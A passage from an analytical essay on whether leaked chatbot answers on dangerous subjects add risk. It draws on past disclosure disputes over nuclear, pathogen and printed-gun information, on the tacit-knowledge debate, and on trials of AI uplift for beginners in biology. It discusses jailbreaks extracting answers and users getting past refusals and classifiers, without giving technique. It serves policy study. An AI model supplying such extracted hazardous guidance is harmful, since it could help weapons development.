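The Progressive ran the article in November 1979, about eight months after the first court order. A month later Morland published corrections based partly on what he had learned during the trial. The lawsuit had delayed the article, but it had also shown readers that the article was mostly right.

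*Wrestling with Leviathan*, published by The Progressive, counts more than 25 earlier publications and broadcasts that had stated "one or more" of the three concepts the government wanted to protect. That does not fully answer Warren, because 25 sources that each give one concept are less useful than one that gives all three and explains how they fit together. AI companies now use the magazine's argument when they say that a chatbot's answer was already public, and their critics use Warren's argument in response.

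India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested hydrogen bombs, but no public evidence connects either programme to the article. A government that had used the article would have little reason to admit it.

### The bird flu papers

The Federation of American Scientists told Warren's court that a technology such as recombinant DNA might one day cause a similar conflict. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for people. In the count that Lewis and colleagues cite, H5N1 had killed 454 of 860 people with confirmed infections, though mild cases may have gone unrecorded. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result with a different experiment. The two teams submitted papers to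 *Science* and *Nature*.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both papers. In December 2011 it voted unanimously against publishing either in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It would accept only versions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Under the plan described in *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, certain authorised researchers would still receive everything.

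This could protect what Bostrom would call the data, but the idea was already public. Fouchier had announced his result at a conference and, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, had described the virus as probably one of the most dangerous that anyone could make. The dispute over the papers then gave the idea far more publicity.

The plan also had practical problems. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that US policy since 1985 had offered only open publication or classification, and officials could hardly classify work that scientists had done in open laboratories. Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that no good international system existed for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to create one.

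In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva, 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The board then reviewed revised manuscripts with more information about how easily the viruses spread, concluded that the research was less dangerous than it had seemed, and reversed its advice. The Dutch government tried to use export controls on its share of the work, but both papers came out in May and June 2012. A voluntary pause in the research lasted longer than the withholding. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes how 39 flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause that lasted about a year.

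The board may have reversed its recommendation because the evidence had changed, or because it had no workable way to withhold anything. Berns's account suggests that both reasons played a part, so the reversal is poor evidence that the first recommendation was wrong.

No known attack or outbreak has followed from the papers. The board's secondary concern, that laboratories trying to repeat the experiments might have accidents, was reasonable. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* notes that incidents in three laboratories in 2003 and 2004 infected six people with the original SARS virus, though no one involved wanted to do harm.

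### A toxin sequence kept back

In 2013 scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported what appeared to be the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. They had found it in bacteria from a baby with botulism, and in their tests none of the existing antitoxins worked against it. They published the discovery but left out the toxin's gene sequence.

*Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP news service, reported that the scientists themselves had proposed withholding the toxin's genetic sequence. They had consulted several federal agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FBI, and the journal planned to release the sequence once an antitoxin existed. In an editorial accompanying the papers, David Relman, the microbiologist who later tested a chatbot for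 an AI company, saw merit in the approach but warned that the benefits would be temporary because the data would inevitably spread.

The danger turned out to be much smaller than it had seemed. The CDC had waited two years to receive the bacteria, according to Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). When its scientists tested the toxin, the antitoxin in the national stockpile protected mice against it. The toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, told CIDRAP that the California team might have used an older and weaker antitoxin, though she called this a guess. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration already knew of the CDC's early results when they published the sequence in December 2014, 14 months after the original papers.

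The sequence was accurate, but it had looked so hazardous because of a false claim that the toxin was untreatable. Other laboratories could not check that claim while California kept the bacteria. The published papers included the claim but left out the sequence, so anyone looking for a weapon could read that the toxin was untreatable, while scientists who wanted to protect people from it had little information to use.

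Lewis and colleagues use the case to argue that secrecy can increase risk. They are probably right, but withholding the bacteria seems to have done more damage than withholding the sequence. The CDC settled the question by testing the toxin. With only a published sequence, a laboratory would first have had to make the toxin, which is what the researchers who withheld it feared a malicious reader would do.

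Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the biosecurity board, disagreed with the decision to keep the sequence from everyone. He said the sequence would have greatly helped other research teams, who eventually had to determine it themselves. He suggested sharing such data confidentially through a neutral third party, or setting a date for its release. But he praised the decision to distribute the bacteria only to vetted laboratories, which let them check the finding without making the strain generally available.

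There is no sign that the sequence leaked before the FDA published it, and no known harm followed. This is the only one of these cases in which the information stayed secret until people with a legitimate reason chose to release it.

### Taking files back

A recall can work when there are few copies and the publisher knows where they are. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article by Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe was the physicist who later gave evidence against Morland's article. *Scientific American* changed the text, then recalled and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed.

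Digital files are harder to recall than printed copies. In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, and his group Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made mostly of 3D-printed plastic. Within days the State Department told the group to take the files down while it decided whether posting them broke arms export rules. Wilson complied, but Forbes had already reported more than 100,000 downloads in two days, and other people were sharing copies elsewhere.

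The group sued in 2015. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states objected and a federal judge blocked it. By then, copies that the judge could not control had been circulating for five years.

The Liberator was not a good gun. When Australian police printed two, one burst on firing. No killing with a Liberator is well documented, but it is harder to be confident that its release did no harm. Other designers have since produced more capable printed guns, and police in several countries have seized them. New York prosecutors alleged that the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024 had used a partly printed pistol. The Liberator may have encouraged these later designs, more by showing that a printed gun could fire than by supplying files, or hobbyists may have developed them without it.

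The US government has also had to recall material it published itself. In March 2006, after pressure from Republican lawmakers, it opened a website of documents captured in Iraq. The lawmakers hoped outside readers would find evidence of banned weapons. Some of the papers described Iraq's nuclear research before the 1991 Gulf War. Officials closed the site that November, after the New York Times asked about those papers. Weapons experts told the newspaper that parts of the material were more detailed than anything else on the internet.

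The government that put this material online had earlier taken a magazine to court over one article. No public evidence links the documents to a later weapons programme. Many of them were in Arabic, which would have slowed readers who did not know the language.

### Openness and restraint in biology

Biologists have argued about such cases for more than 20 years. Supporters of openness point out that defenders need dangerous information too. If health agencies know which mutations help bird flu spread, they can look for those mutations in wild birds. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the bad actors in the flu case, because keeping the results secret would have made a natural outbreak harder to prevent.

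Openness can also prevent accidents. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. The Australian government favoured publication partly because another laboratory might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without expecting it to become deadlier. Critics feared that the paper would help someone modify smallpox, a relative of mousepox. Another Australian team thought the result was predictable and the experiment was a mistake. Others credited the paper with prompting research into smallpox drugs.

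Esvelt argues that a single well-meaning scientist can irretrievably release a hazard, so authors, editors and journalists should be more cautious than they are. This is Warren's reasoning applied to biology, because a decision to publish, unlike a decision to withhold, can't be reversed later. Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it.

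Disclosure cannot be undone, so waiting keeps a choice open, but whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what happens during it. A bank can repair its software before anyone publishes the flaw, and the botulinum scientists wanted time for someone to develop an antitoxin. Warren, by contrast, thought that slowing the spread of hydrogen bombs mattered in itself, and cited Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons, which arrived too late to change the outcome of the war.

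Waiting to release information can also cause irreversible losses. If an outbreak begins while researchers lack the data they need for a treatment, people can die because that data was kept secret. The argument for waiting also needs some estimate of how likely misuse is. If it applied to every conceivable misuse, it would justify withholding a great deal of ordinary biology, since much of it could help someone do harm.

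Esvelt does not want general secrecy, because he thinks most scientists share their plans too late and that advice from other experts before an experiment would prevent many hazards. He and his colleagues consulted widely before they described a gene drive, a method for spreading engineered traits through wild populations, and went ahead because the experts thought it would be difficult to misuse. But he prefers confidential review for work on building viruses that infect mammals. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* also calls for independent review of proposed experiments. Esvelt also wants suppliers of synthetic DNA to check every order for dangerous sequences, which could stop someone who already has the information.

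Lewis and colleagues cite critics of restriction who argue that censorship only drives worrying research underground, and that scientists need a free flow of knowledge to learn which threats are real. The botulinum case gives the second claim some support. But journals have rarely tested restriction. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* notes that editors and reviewers eventually chose to publish the disputed work on the 1918 flu virus, H5N1 and horsepox, and that only a minority of life-science journals had written policies on misuse.

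Recent proposals fall between publishing everything and classifying it. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, from August 2026, recommends agreed criteria for removing or delaying particular details of methods. It also proposes secure platforms that give genuine researchers different levels of access to high-risk data and record who viewed what. This is close to what Relman and Keim asked for after the botulinum papers, and it would supply the system that Berns said was missing in 2012. Such a system would work only for data not already on the open web.

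### Whether the cases apply to chatbot answers

In the five main cases, dangerous information came out and the disasters that people feared did not follow. This offers some reassurance about leaked chatbot answers, but five cases are too few to show that such leaks will do little harm. If each release had a one in five chance of leading to serious harm, all five would still turn out harmless about a third of the time.

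The number of people who tried to use the information matters more than the number of releases. A release that led to no harm provides very little evidence that the information was safe to publish if nobody tried to use it. Nobody knows how many people seriously tried to use Morland's article or the flu papers, and the number may be zero. Even people who try may fail for reasons unrelated to secrecy, as some well-funded weapons programmes have.

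The best-known cases may be the milder ones. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and potentially hazardous result, threw out their virus stocks and never published. Relman told CIDRAP that he imagined scientists had often withheld findings without anyone hearing of it. If the worst discoveries stayed secret, the public record makes release look safer than it is.

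The public information that Lewis and colleagues connect to weapons programmes was not technical. They report that the Geneva Protocol's condemnation of biological weapons persuaded Japan that Western powers considered such weapons useful, and that American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own programme. Historians might dispute how much these statements contributed, but the two cases suggest that news coverage of a chatbot's dangerous answer could influence people who never see the answer.

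A chatbot's answer also differs from these publications because it reaches the user within seconds, with no author or editor who could be asked to withhold or cut it. The government learned about Morland's article from a professor who had seen a draft, and the flu papers were with journals and officials for months. An AI developer has to block the answer beforehand, through refusal training and classifiers. Professional testers can still decide whether to publish what they extract, but other users are accountable to no one. Once a user posts the text, the situation resembles that of the Liberator, except that the State Department knew whom to contact in that case, while officials may not know who posted the chatbot's answer.

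Suppressing a single text may also achieve less than it did in 1979. Morland took six months to write his article, while a person with a working jailbreak can ask a chatbot for another version of its answer the same afternoon. However, government experts confirmed in court statements that Morland was broadly right, and a chatbot's answer usually comes with no such confirmation. A developer or government could provide it by publicly calling a particular answer dangerous.

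The likely users also differ. Lewis and colleagues argue that easily rediscovered information can circulate fairly safely when the only likely misusers are few and sophisticated, because they would find it anyway. When there are many unsophisticated misusers, publicising even easy information is risky, because some of them would not have found it themselves. A hydrogen bomb fits the first situation, while a chatbot with millions of users is closer to the second. The Liberator files, the only one of the five cases to give usable instructions to an ordinary person with modest equipment, are also the hardest to call harmless.

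## What written instructions leave out

A 3D printer followed the Liberator's files exactly and did much of the skilled work. A person usually has to carry out a chatbot's instructions, and two people following the same instructions can get very different results.

Written instructions often leave out tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice. A neighbour who has copied a plum jam recipe onto a card can measure everything correctly, cook the jam for the stated time, and still find that it stays runny.

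The recipe's owner may have left out a step he could have written down, such as dropping a little jam on a saucer from the freezer to see whether it wrinkles. He has done this for so many years that he no longer thinks of it as part of the recipe, but he could explain it in a sentence if asked.

The timings also depend on the pan and the fruit. He worked them out with a wide pan and sour plums from his own tree, while she has a narrow pan and riper plums. He couldn't have put the right adjustment on the card, because he has never cooked with her pan or plums.

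He can also feel the jam thicken through the spoon. He could tell her that the spoon starts to drag, but she won't know how much drag is enough until she has made several batches and probably spoiled a few.

Only the feel of the spoon is tacit in the strictest sense, but many writers use the term more broadly. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) applies it to any skill or technique that people can't readily write down and have to learn by doing or by example, including what they pick up by working in a team. Some of the disagreement about whether AI can supply tacit knowledge is about what the term covers.

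### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons could, in an important but qualified sense, be uninvented. People who think nuclear disarmament is impossible often claim the opposite.

"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" accepts that the contents of physics textbooks will survive anything short of social catastrophe. But it argues that designing a weapon also takes judgement that exists only in the people who have done it. If those people die without training successors, their judgement is lost, and anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to go through something like the original invention again.

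Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes partly from countries that had the plans for the atomic bomb. They summarised it in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, yet they took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project to copy the same bomb, even though several of its scientists had worked on the original.

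The Soviet delay is an imperfect measure of missing skill, because the country had to build a plutonium industry after a ruinous war, which would have been slow even with experienced designers. Dennis describes a closer comparison in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. In 1952 the United States decided to open a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose designers had access to everything that the first laboratory, Los Alamos, had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one didn't knock over the tower that held the device. Inexperience may not fully explain the failures, because they were also trying unfamiliar designs.

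MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers, who insisted that computer simulations could not replace human judgement. The designers were in a good position to know, but they also had an interest in saying so, since their jobs depended on that judgement being valued.

Dennis's more modest conclusion fits this history better. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. The Soviet Union and Britain did both get the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that their research doesn't rule out someone making a crude device fairly quickly by taking shortcuts.

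A published document can survive intact after everyone has lost the ability to use it, so publishing knowledge may not make it permanent. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* sets the writer Jonathan Schell's view that nobody can erase the knowledge beside Christopher Ford's point that a country may find it terribly hard to relearn skills it once had. Both can be right, because the plans may last longer than the skill. More recently, Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, included the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

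An old document can also become usable when machines replace the skill it requires. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a standard method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines, so a user now needs only to learn how to operate the machine.

It is uncertain how much of the uninvention argument applies to biology. Very few people have ever designed a nuclear weapon, and a ban could end the training of new designers. In biology, only the skills specific to weapons could disappear, because universities and companies teach general laboratory skills every year for ordinary purposes.

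### State programmes and Aum Shinrikyo

Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) studied past biological weapons programmes and found that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. Results also depended on how a programme organised its work, how well its managers ran it, and whether its scientists could learn from each other. Secrecy made all of this harder because it kept people from talking freely about their work and passing on their skills easily.

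*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, describes a Soviet institute in Russia that designed anthrax and smallpox weapons and sent other facilities extensive written protocols along with samples. Staff at those facilities still couldn't produce the weapons until the original designers came to help in person.

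The staff at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, took five years to produce the anthrax weapon, even though they had the documents and the backing of a state. The weapon's designers eventually came and filled the gaps in what the staff knew, but adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments, and the result differed from the original. A stranger with only the documents would presumably have done worse.

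But the staff at Stepnogorsk were trying to produce a military weapon in a factory. A small group might have a much less demanding aim, so nobody can work out from those five years how long a smaller project would take.

Ouagrham-Gormley later expanded her research into a book based on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Reviewers in an ISSF roundtable thought the empirical work was outstanding. NCEEER's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* also concluded that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure were not enough. It too examined a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, apparently the same one, so it adds less independent support than a study of another country would.

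Terrorist groups have provided less evidence, because very few have made a serious attempt. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, made the largest known effort. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a doctor. On several occasions in the early 1990s, the cult released biological material that it hoped would cause mass casualties, but no one is known to have been harmed. It later killed people with a chemical weapon.

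Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, thinks the cult's case shows the importance of tacit knowledge in work with living organisms. The programme's leader had advanced training in the wrong specialty and lacked practical experience with bacteria. The main study of the cult, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), drew on interviews with insiders. Richard Danzig, who led the study, made the same point when an earlier edition came out, saying that the work required a "hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

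Aum's failure had several other causes. Bleek blames bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and describes a group with a short attention span whose leader changed its priorities on a whim. In 1990, after police arrested three leaders over a land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. That episode supports Ouagrham-Gormley's point about secrecy, but it has little to do with laboratory skills.

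The case is good evidence that a group with money and some education can fail to produce a weapon. It is much weaker evidence that expert advice would not have helped, because a patient adviser might have talked the cult out of some of its mistakes. Bleek warns against generalizing from one very strange group, and thinks later groups may be less inept.

### Brent and McKelvey's case that much of it can be written down

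In 2011 a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training built a bomb and set it off in Oslo. He worked alone and learned mostly from the internet. In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (RAND, December 2025), Brent and McKelvey use his case to argue that tacit knowledge is a much weaker barrier than safety assessments assume.

A University of Virginia researcher who reviewed the paper in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) stresses that the attacker had to go beyond written instructions, choosing between alternatives and repeatedly solving unexpected problems. He therefore needed practical skill, but he could acquire it by trial and error without a teacher. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people pass on some skills only by working side by side for long periods, but the Norwegian case suggests that a determined person can sometimes manage without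 this.

However, he is a single success, and nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up. He also worked with chemicals. Brent and McKelvey claim that his procedures were more complex than the ones laboratories use for animal viruses, but a simpler procedure can still be harder to learn from written instructions if it depends on feel. Bleek thinks that tacit knowledge matters more with living organisms than with chemicals. Bleek also notes that the attacker's manifesto advocated biological weapons and that no evidence has emerged that he was able to make them, although he may never have tried.

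Brent and McKelvey also make a broader argument that does not depend on this one man's case. They divide a technical project into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and performing procedures, and argue that a language model can give useful guidance on each in words. They cite past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses as evidence that text can convey such work.

MacKenzie and Spinardi define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. The saucer in the freezer is an example of knowledge that has not been written down, and the feel of the spoon is an example of knowledge that perhaps cannot be. The definition leaves room for Brent and McKelvey's argument, which is in effect that experts have mistaken a lot of the first kind for the second.

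They are probably right about some of it, but the argument depends partly on how tacit knowledge is defined. Under one definition that the Virginia review discusses, knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. Each newly written tip then shrinks the tacit category, but this doesn't show that the category will ever be empty, or that what remains is unimportant. People on the other side have a similar problem, because they can explain away any success by saying that the person must have had the tacit knowledge already.

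Brent and McKelvey tested whether 2024 models could supply the words that written instructions leave out. They asked Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for help with recovering live poliovirus, which they consider a fair test case for other dangerous viruses. They concluded from the accuracy of the guidance that the models could already help a motivated user develop a biological weapon.

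The dialogues are evidence about the quality of the instructions, and they weaken any claim that models can provide only textbook facts, but they don't show that a beginner could have carried the instructions out. Brent and McKelvey also knew what a complete answer should contain, which makes it easier to ask the right questions. A beginner who has never heard of the saucer test, for example, won't ask why the recipe omits it.

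### The reply that beginners can't recognise bad advice

In her Georgetown article, Ouagrham-Gormley rejects Brent and McKelvey's position without naming them. She argues that users without enough training in a field can't judge whether a model's guidance is accurate. She points to recent experiments in which AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting advice contained critical errors that a non-expert would have missed.

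This argument is persuasive for someone who only reads the advice. Someone who tries it also learns something from the result, since anyone can see that jam is runny. But, as with the muddled bread recipe, the result alone doesn't show which step was wrong, and in some work a failure isn't obvious until much later. The Norwegian attacker evidently learned enough from his failures to continue, while Aum made repeated attempts and never corrected whatever was wrong.

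Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that even perfect instructions would not give the user laboratory skills or the expertise to adapt a method to local conditions. She thinks some analysts have defined tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that anyone could write down with better tools. In her account, individuals may use skills without knowing it. Teams develop shared knowledge that no single member fully has, and much of it disappears when the team splits up. Organisations have their own habits of working and reasoning, which affect whether people learn from each other.

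Written advice would be least able to replace the team's knowledge, because no member could write all of it down. This is a strong objection to the idea that a chatbot could replace a state weapons programme. It may matter less for one person with a smaller aim, who has no team to coordinate. Ouagrham-Gormley would answer that one person is unlikely to have every skill a biological weapon requires, and that assessments of AI usually examine only the earliest stage of the work. The Norwegian did complete every stage of his project, but it was of a different kind.

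She adds that people have predicted since the 1980s that new technologies would remove the need for expertise. Marris and colleagues quote one article's prediction that synthetic biology, which tries to make living things easier to engineer, would "eliminate" the barriers that tacit knowledge creates. This record justifies only moderate scepticism about the latest prediction, because a chatbot, unlike a DNA synthesiser, can at least try to answer a question about what went wrong in an experiment.

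Revill and Jefferson take a middle position, arguing that information and communications technology has already partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

### A saved transcript compared with a live conversation

A leaked transcript and a live model differ in how well they can make up for what the reader doesn't know.

| Missing knowledge | Saved transcript | Live assistance |
|---|---|---|
| What experts could write down but usually don't | Present only if it came up in the original conversation | Available if the model knows it and either offers it or gets the right question |
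| What depends on local materials and equipment | Suited to the original user's situation, if to anyone's | Adjustable if the user describes the situation correctly |
| What only the hands learn | Absent | Absent, although advice may make practice more efficient |

The card doesn't explain why the neighbour's jam is runny. If she asks a chatbot, it may ask how long she boiled the jam, and she will say ten minutes. The jam only simmered, but she doesn't mention this because she doesn't know the difference matters. The chatbot says the ripe plums are the cause and suggests lemon juice. The recipe's owner would have seen from the doorway that the jam wasn't boiling.

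A model can therefore misdiagnose the error even with perfect knowledge of jam, because it relies on a description from someone who doesn't know what to look for. A photograph of the pan might have helped, but only if she had taken it at the right moment.

A transcript can contain some troubleshooting if the original user got stuck and asked for help. This helps a later reader who makes the same mistake, but a reader who makes a different one may apply the wrong remedy.

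If Brent and McKelvey are right, a long transcript full of good follow-up questions could be quite valuable to a beginner, since it would contain much of what experts normally leave unwritten. A short list of steps would be less useful. Live assistance would be more valuable than either, because it can respond to the beginner's own problems, and a persistent beginner could eventually overcome most of the remaining ones through practice.

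If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, most beginners would fail whether they had a transcript or live assistance, because neither gives them the skill to carry out the work or the judgement to notice bad advice. People with relevant training would gain more from both. They could adapt a transcript to their own laboratory, though they would still have to test the result. A leaked transcript would then be more concerning if a few professionals had it than if thousands of amateurs did.

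Researchers could test these two views on harmless laboratory tasks by letting some beginners question a model and giving others only a good transcript from it. Brent and McKelvey's view implies that the first group would do much better. Ouagrham-Gormley's view implies that the difference would be small, and that a few weeks beside an experienced scientist would help more than either the model or the transcript.

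## What trials show about live AI help compared with reading

No published trial seems to have compared beginners using a live model with beginners given only a saved transcript. Researchers have mostly tested whether a model helps people who already have internet access, which is a related but different question.

### What the usual trial compares

In the usual uplift trial, one group can use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other can use both the internet and a model. Neither group is in the same position as someone reading a leaked transcript. People with only the internet have to work out what to search for, decide which pages to trust, and fit the pieces together. Someone reading a transcript starts with an answer the model has already put together, but can't ask the model anything.

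The uplift in such a trial is therefore the sum of what a saved answer would add to the internet and what the chance to keep asking would add to the saved answer. Suppose 20% of the internet group and 50% of the model group finish a task. The trial can't show whether a saved answer alone would have raised the figure to 45%, in which case a leak would pass on most of the help, or only to 25%.

Even a finding of no uplift is ambiguous. If the model's first answer helps people but its later replies mislead them, the two effects can cancel out, and the model group could do no better than the internet group. Someone who had read only the first answer would then have done better than either group. A posted transcript may also be more useful than a typical live session, because people can choose their best one to post.

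### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

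They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure tiny volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. The researchers told them the goal of each task but gave no instructions, and the stock list included materials they did not need. They could try each task as often as they liked.

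Of the 153 participants, 76 could use the internet but not AI, and 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers can't explain a poor result. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the cell, DNA and virus tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes are far too few to show that the models didn't help, though the result is often reported that way. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and outside forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

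The cell task is more informative because more people completed it. In the model group 68.8% did, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% compared with 62.5%). The model group also finished about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a single statistical analysis. They estimated that access to a model would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate drop in the success rate, no effect, and a rise to more than two and a half times the original rate, though the estimated probability of some gain was about 86%. The pooled analysis makes better use of the data than the main measure does, but it deserves less weight than a planned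 test because the researchers added it afterward.

People with models also got further. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on each step except the last one in the DNA task. This could matter a great deal to someone who had more than eight weeks, since a person who gets further is presumably closer to finishing. But it could also mean that the models helped people reach the hard part sooner and were no use with the hard part itself.

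Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Much of what they needed to learn was visual, such as how healthy cells look or how to handle a flask without contaminating it, and a text transcript can only describe these things.

As the weeks passed, the people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Those who used the models more did no better on the cell task, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Some of them may not have known what was worth showing.

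The trial also left out part of a real project. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and let people do the tasks separately rather than as one continuous procedure.

### Wrong advice in the DNA task

Before assembling the DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list. Those with models placed their first orders sooner than those without, and were right about as often. The models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, even though this step depends purely on information and so seems like one where a model should have been most useful.

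Hong and colleagues originally counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them completed the DNA task, so the other 44 seemed to have failed in the lab work. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had ordered the right pieces of DNA along with others, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt.

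On this count, 12 of the 29 people who could have succeeded did (41%). Rodriguez and colleagues argue that bad advice explains part of the trial's disappointing result, and that a lack of hands-on skill, or tacit knowledge, was not the only barrier. That seems right, but 17 people still failed with the correct pieces and method. The 29 may also have been more careful than everyone else. If so, the others would have done worse than 41% even with perfect advice. The internet group, which received no advice from a model, completed the DNA task at least as often.

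Of the 60 people in the model group who ordered materials, 31 ended up with the wrong pieces or the wrong method. A saved answer with the correct choices could have spared all 31 that mistake, but one with the wrong choices would mislead every reader who trusted it. Someone with a live model can ask again or try a different model.

### Beginners at a computer

A second trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with no laboratory work. (The lead researchers work at the AI company Scale AI and are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied text in web crawls.) Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes without. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one longer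 task each, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest tasks.

Accuracy rose from about 5% with only the internet to just over 17% with models, or by a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, which compare right answers with wrong ones. The increase was large, although people with models still got most answers wrong.

Beginners with AI models did better than the internet group on seven of the eight question sets. On a test of practical problems in virology, they scored 28%, compared with 5% for beginners without models and 22% for experts who had the internet but no AI. They beat the experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate how well the beginners did relative to them.

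Models working alone often beat beginners who had models to help them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% and the assisted beginners scored 25%. The beginners may have distrusted correct answers or asked poor questions. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general exam, assisted beginners scored 28% and the best model scored 21%.

If beginners get worse results with a model than the model gets alone, a saved copy of its answer to a well-worded question could be more useful to them than their own conversation with it. This applies only when the answer is the whole task, because a saved copy wouldn't help someone who had the right answer but couldn't carry it out.

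According to the paper's summary, 89.6% of participants with access to models reported little difficulty in obtaining information that could be misused. The detailed results support a slightly weaker claim, that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. A participant could meet a refusal and not mention it, and the researchers relied partly on AI to classify the written comments. On one virology task, refusals were common enough that the researchers list them as a limitation. The figure is good evidence that the safeguards did not frustrate most participants, but it doesn't measure how often the models refused.

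That virology task was also the only one on which models did not help. People with only the internet scored 0.58 out of 1 and people with models scored 0.53, which is no clear difference. For this task, the researchers gave everyone the published paper describing the method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this changed the task from finding the right literature to interpreting it.

Of these trials, this one comes closest to comparing live assistance with a text. Both groups began with the right document, and being able to question a model gave no measurable benefit. If that held more widely, most of a model's value would come from finding and selecting material, and a saved answer would keep most of that value.

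This was only one task, however, and it had several problems. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants and did not give the models the paper, and some models refused to help. A scientific paper is also harder for a beginner to read than a chatbot's explanation, so the people without models may have had a less helpful text than someone reading a transcript would.

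### How both results can be true

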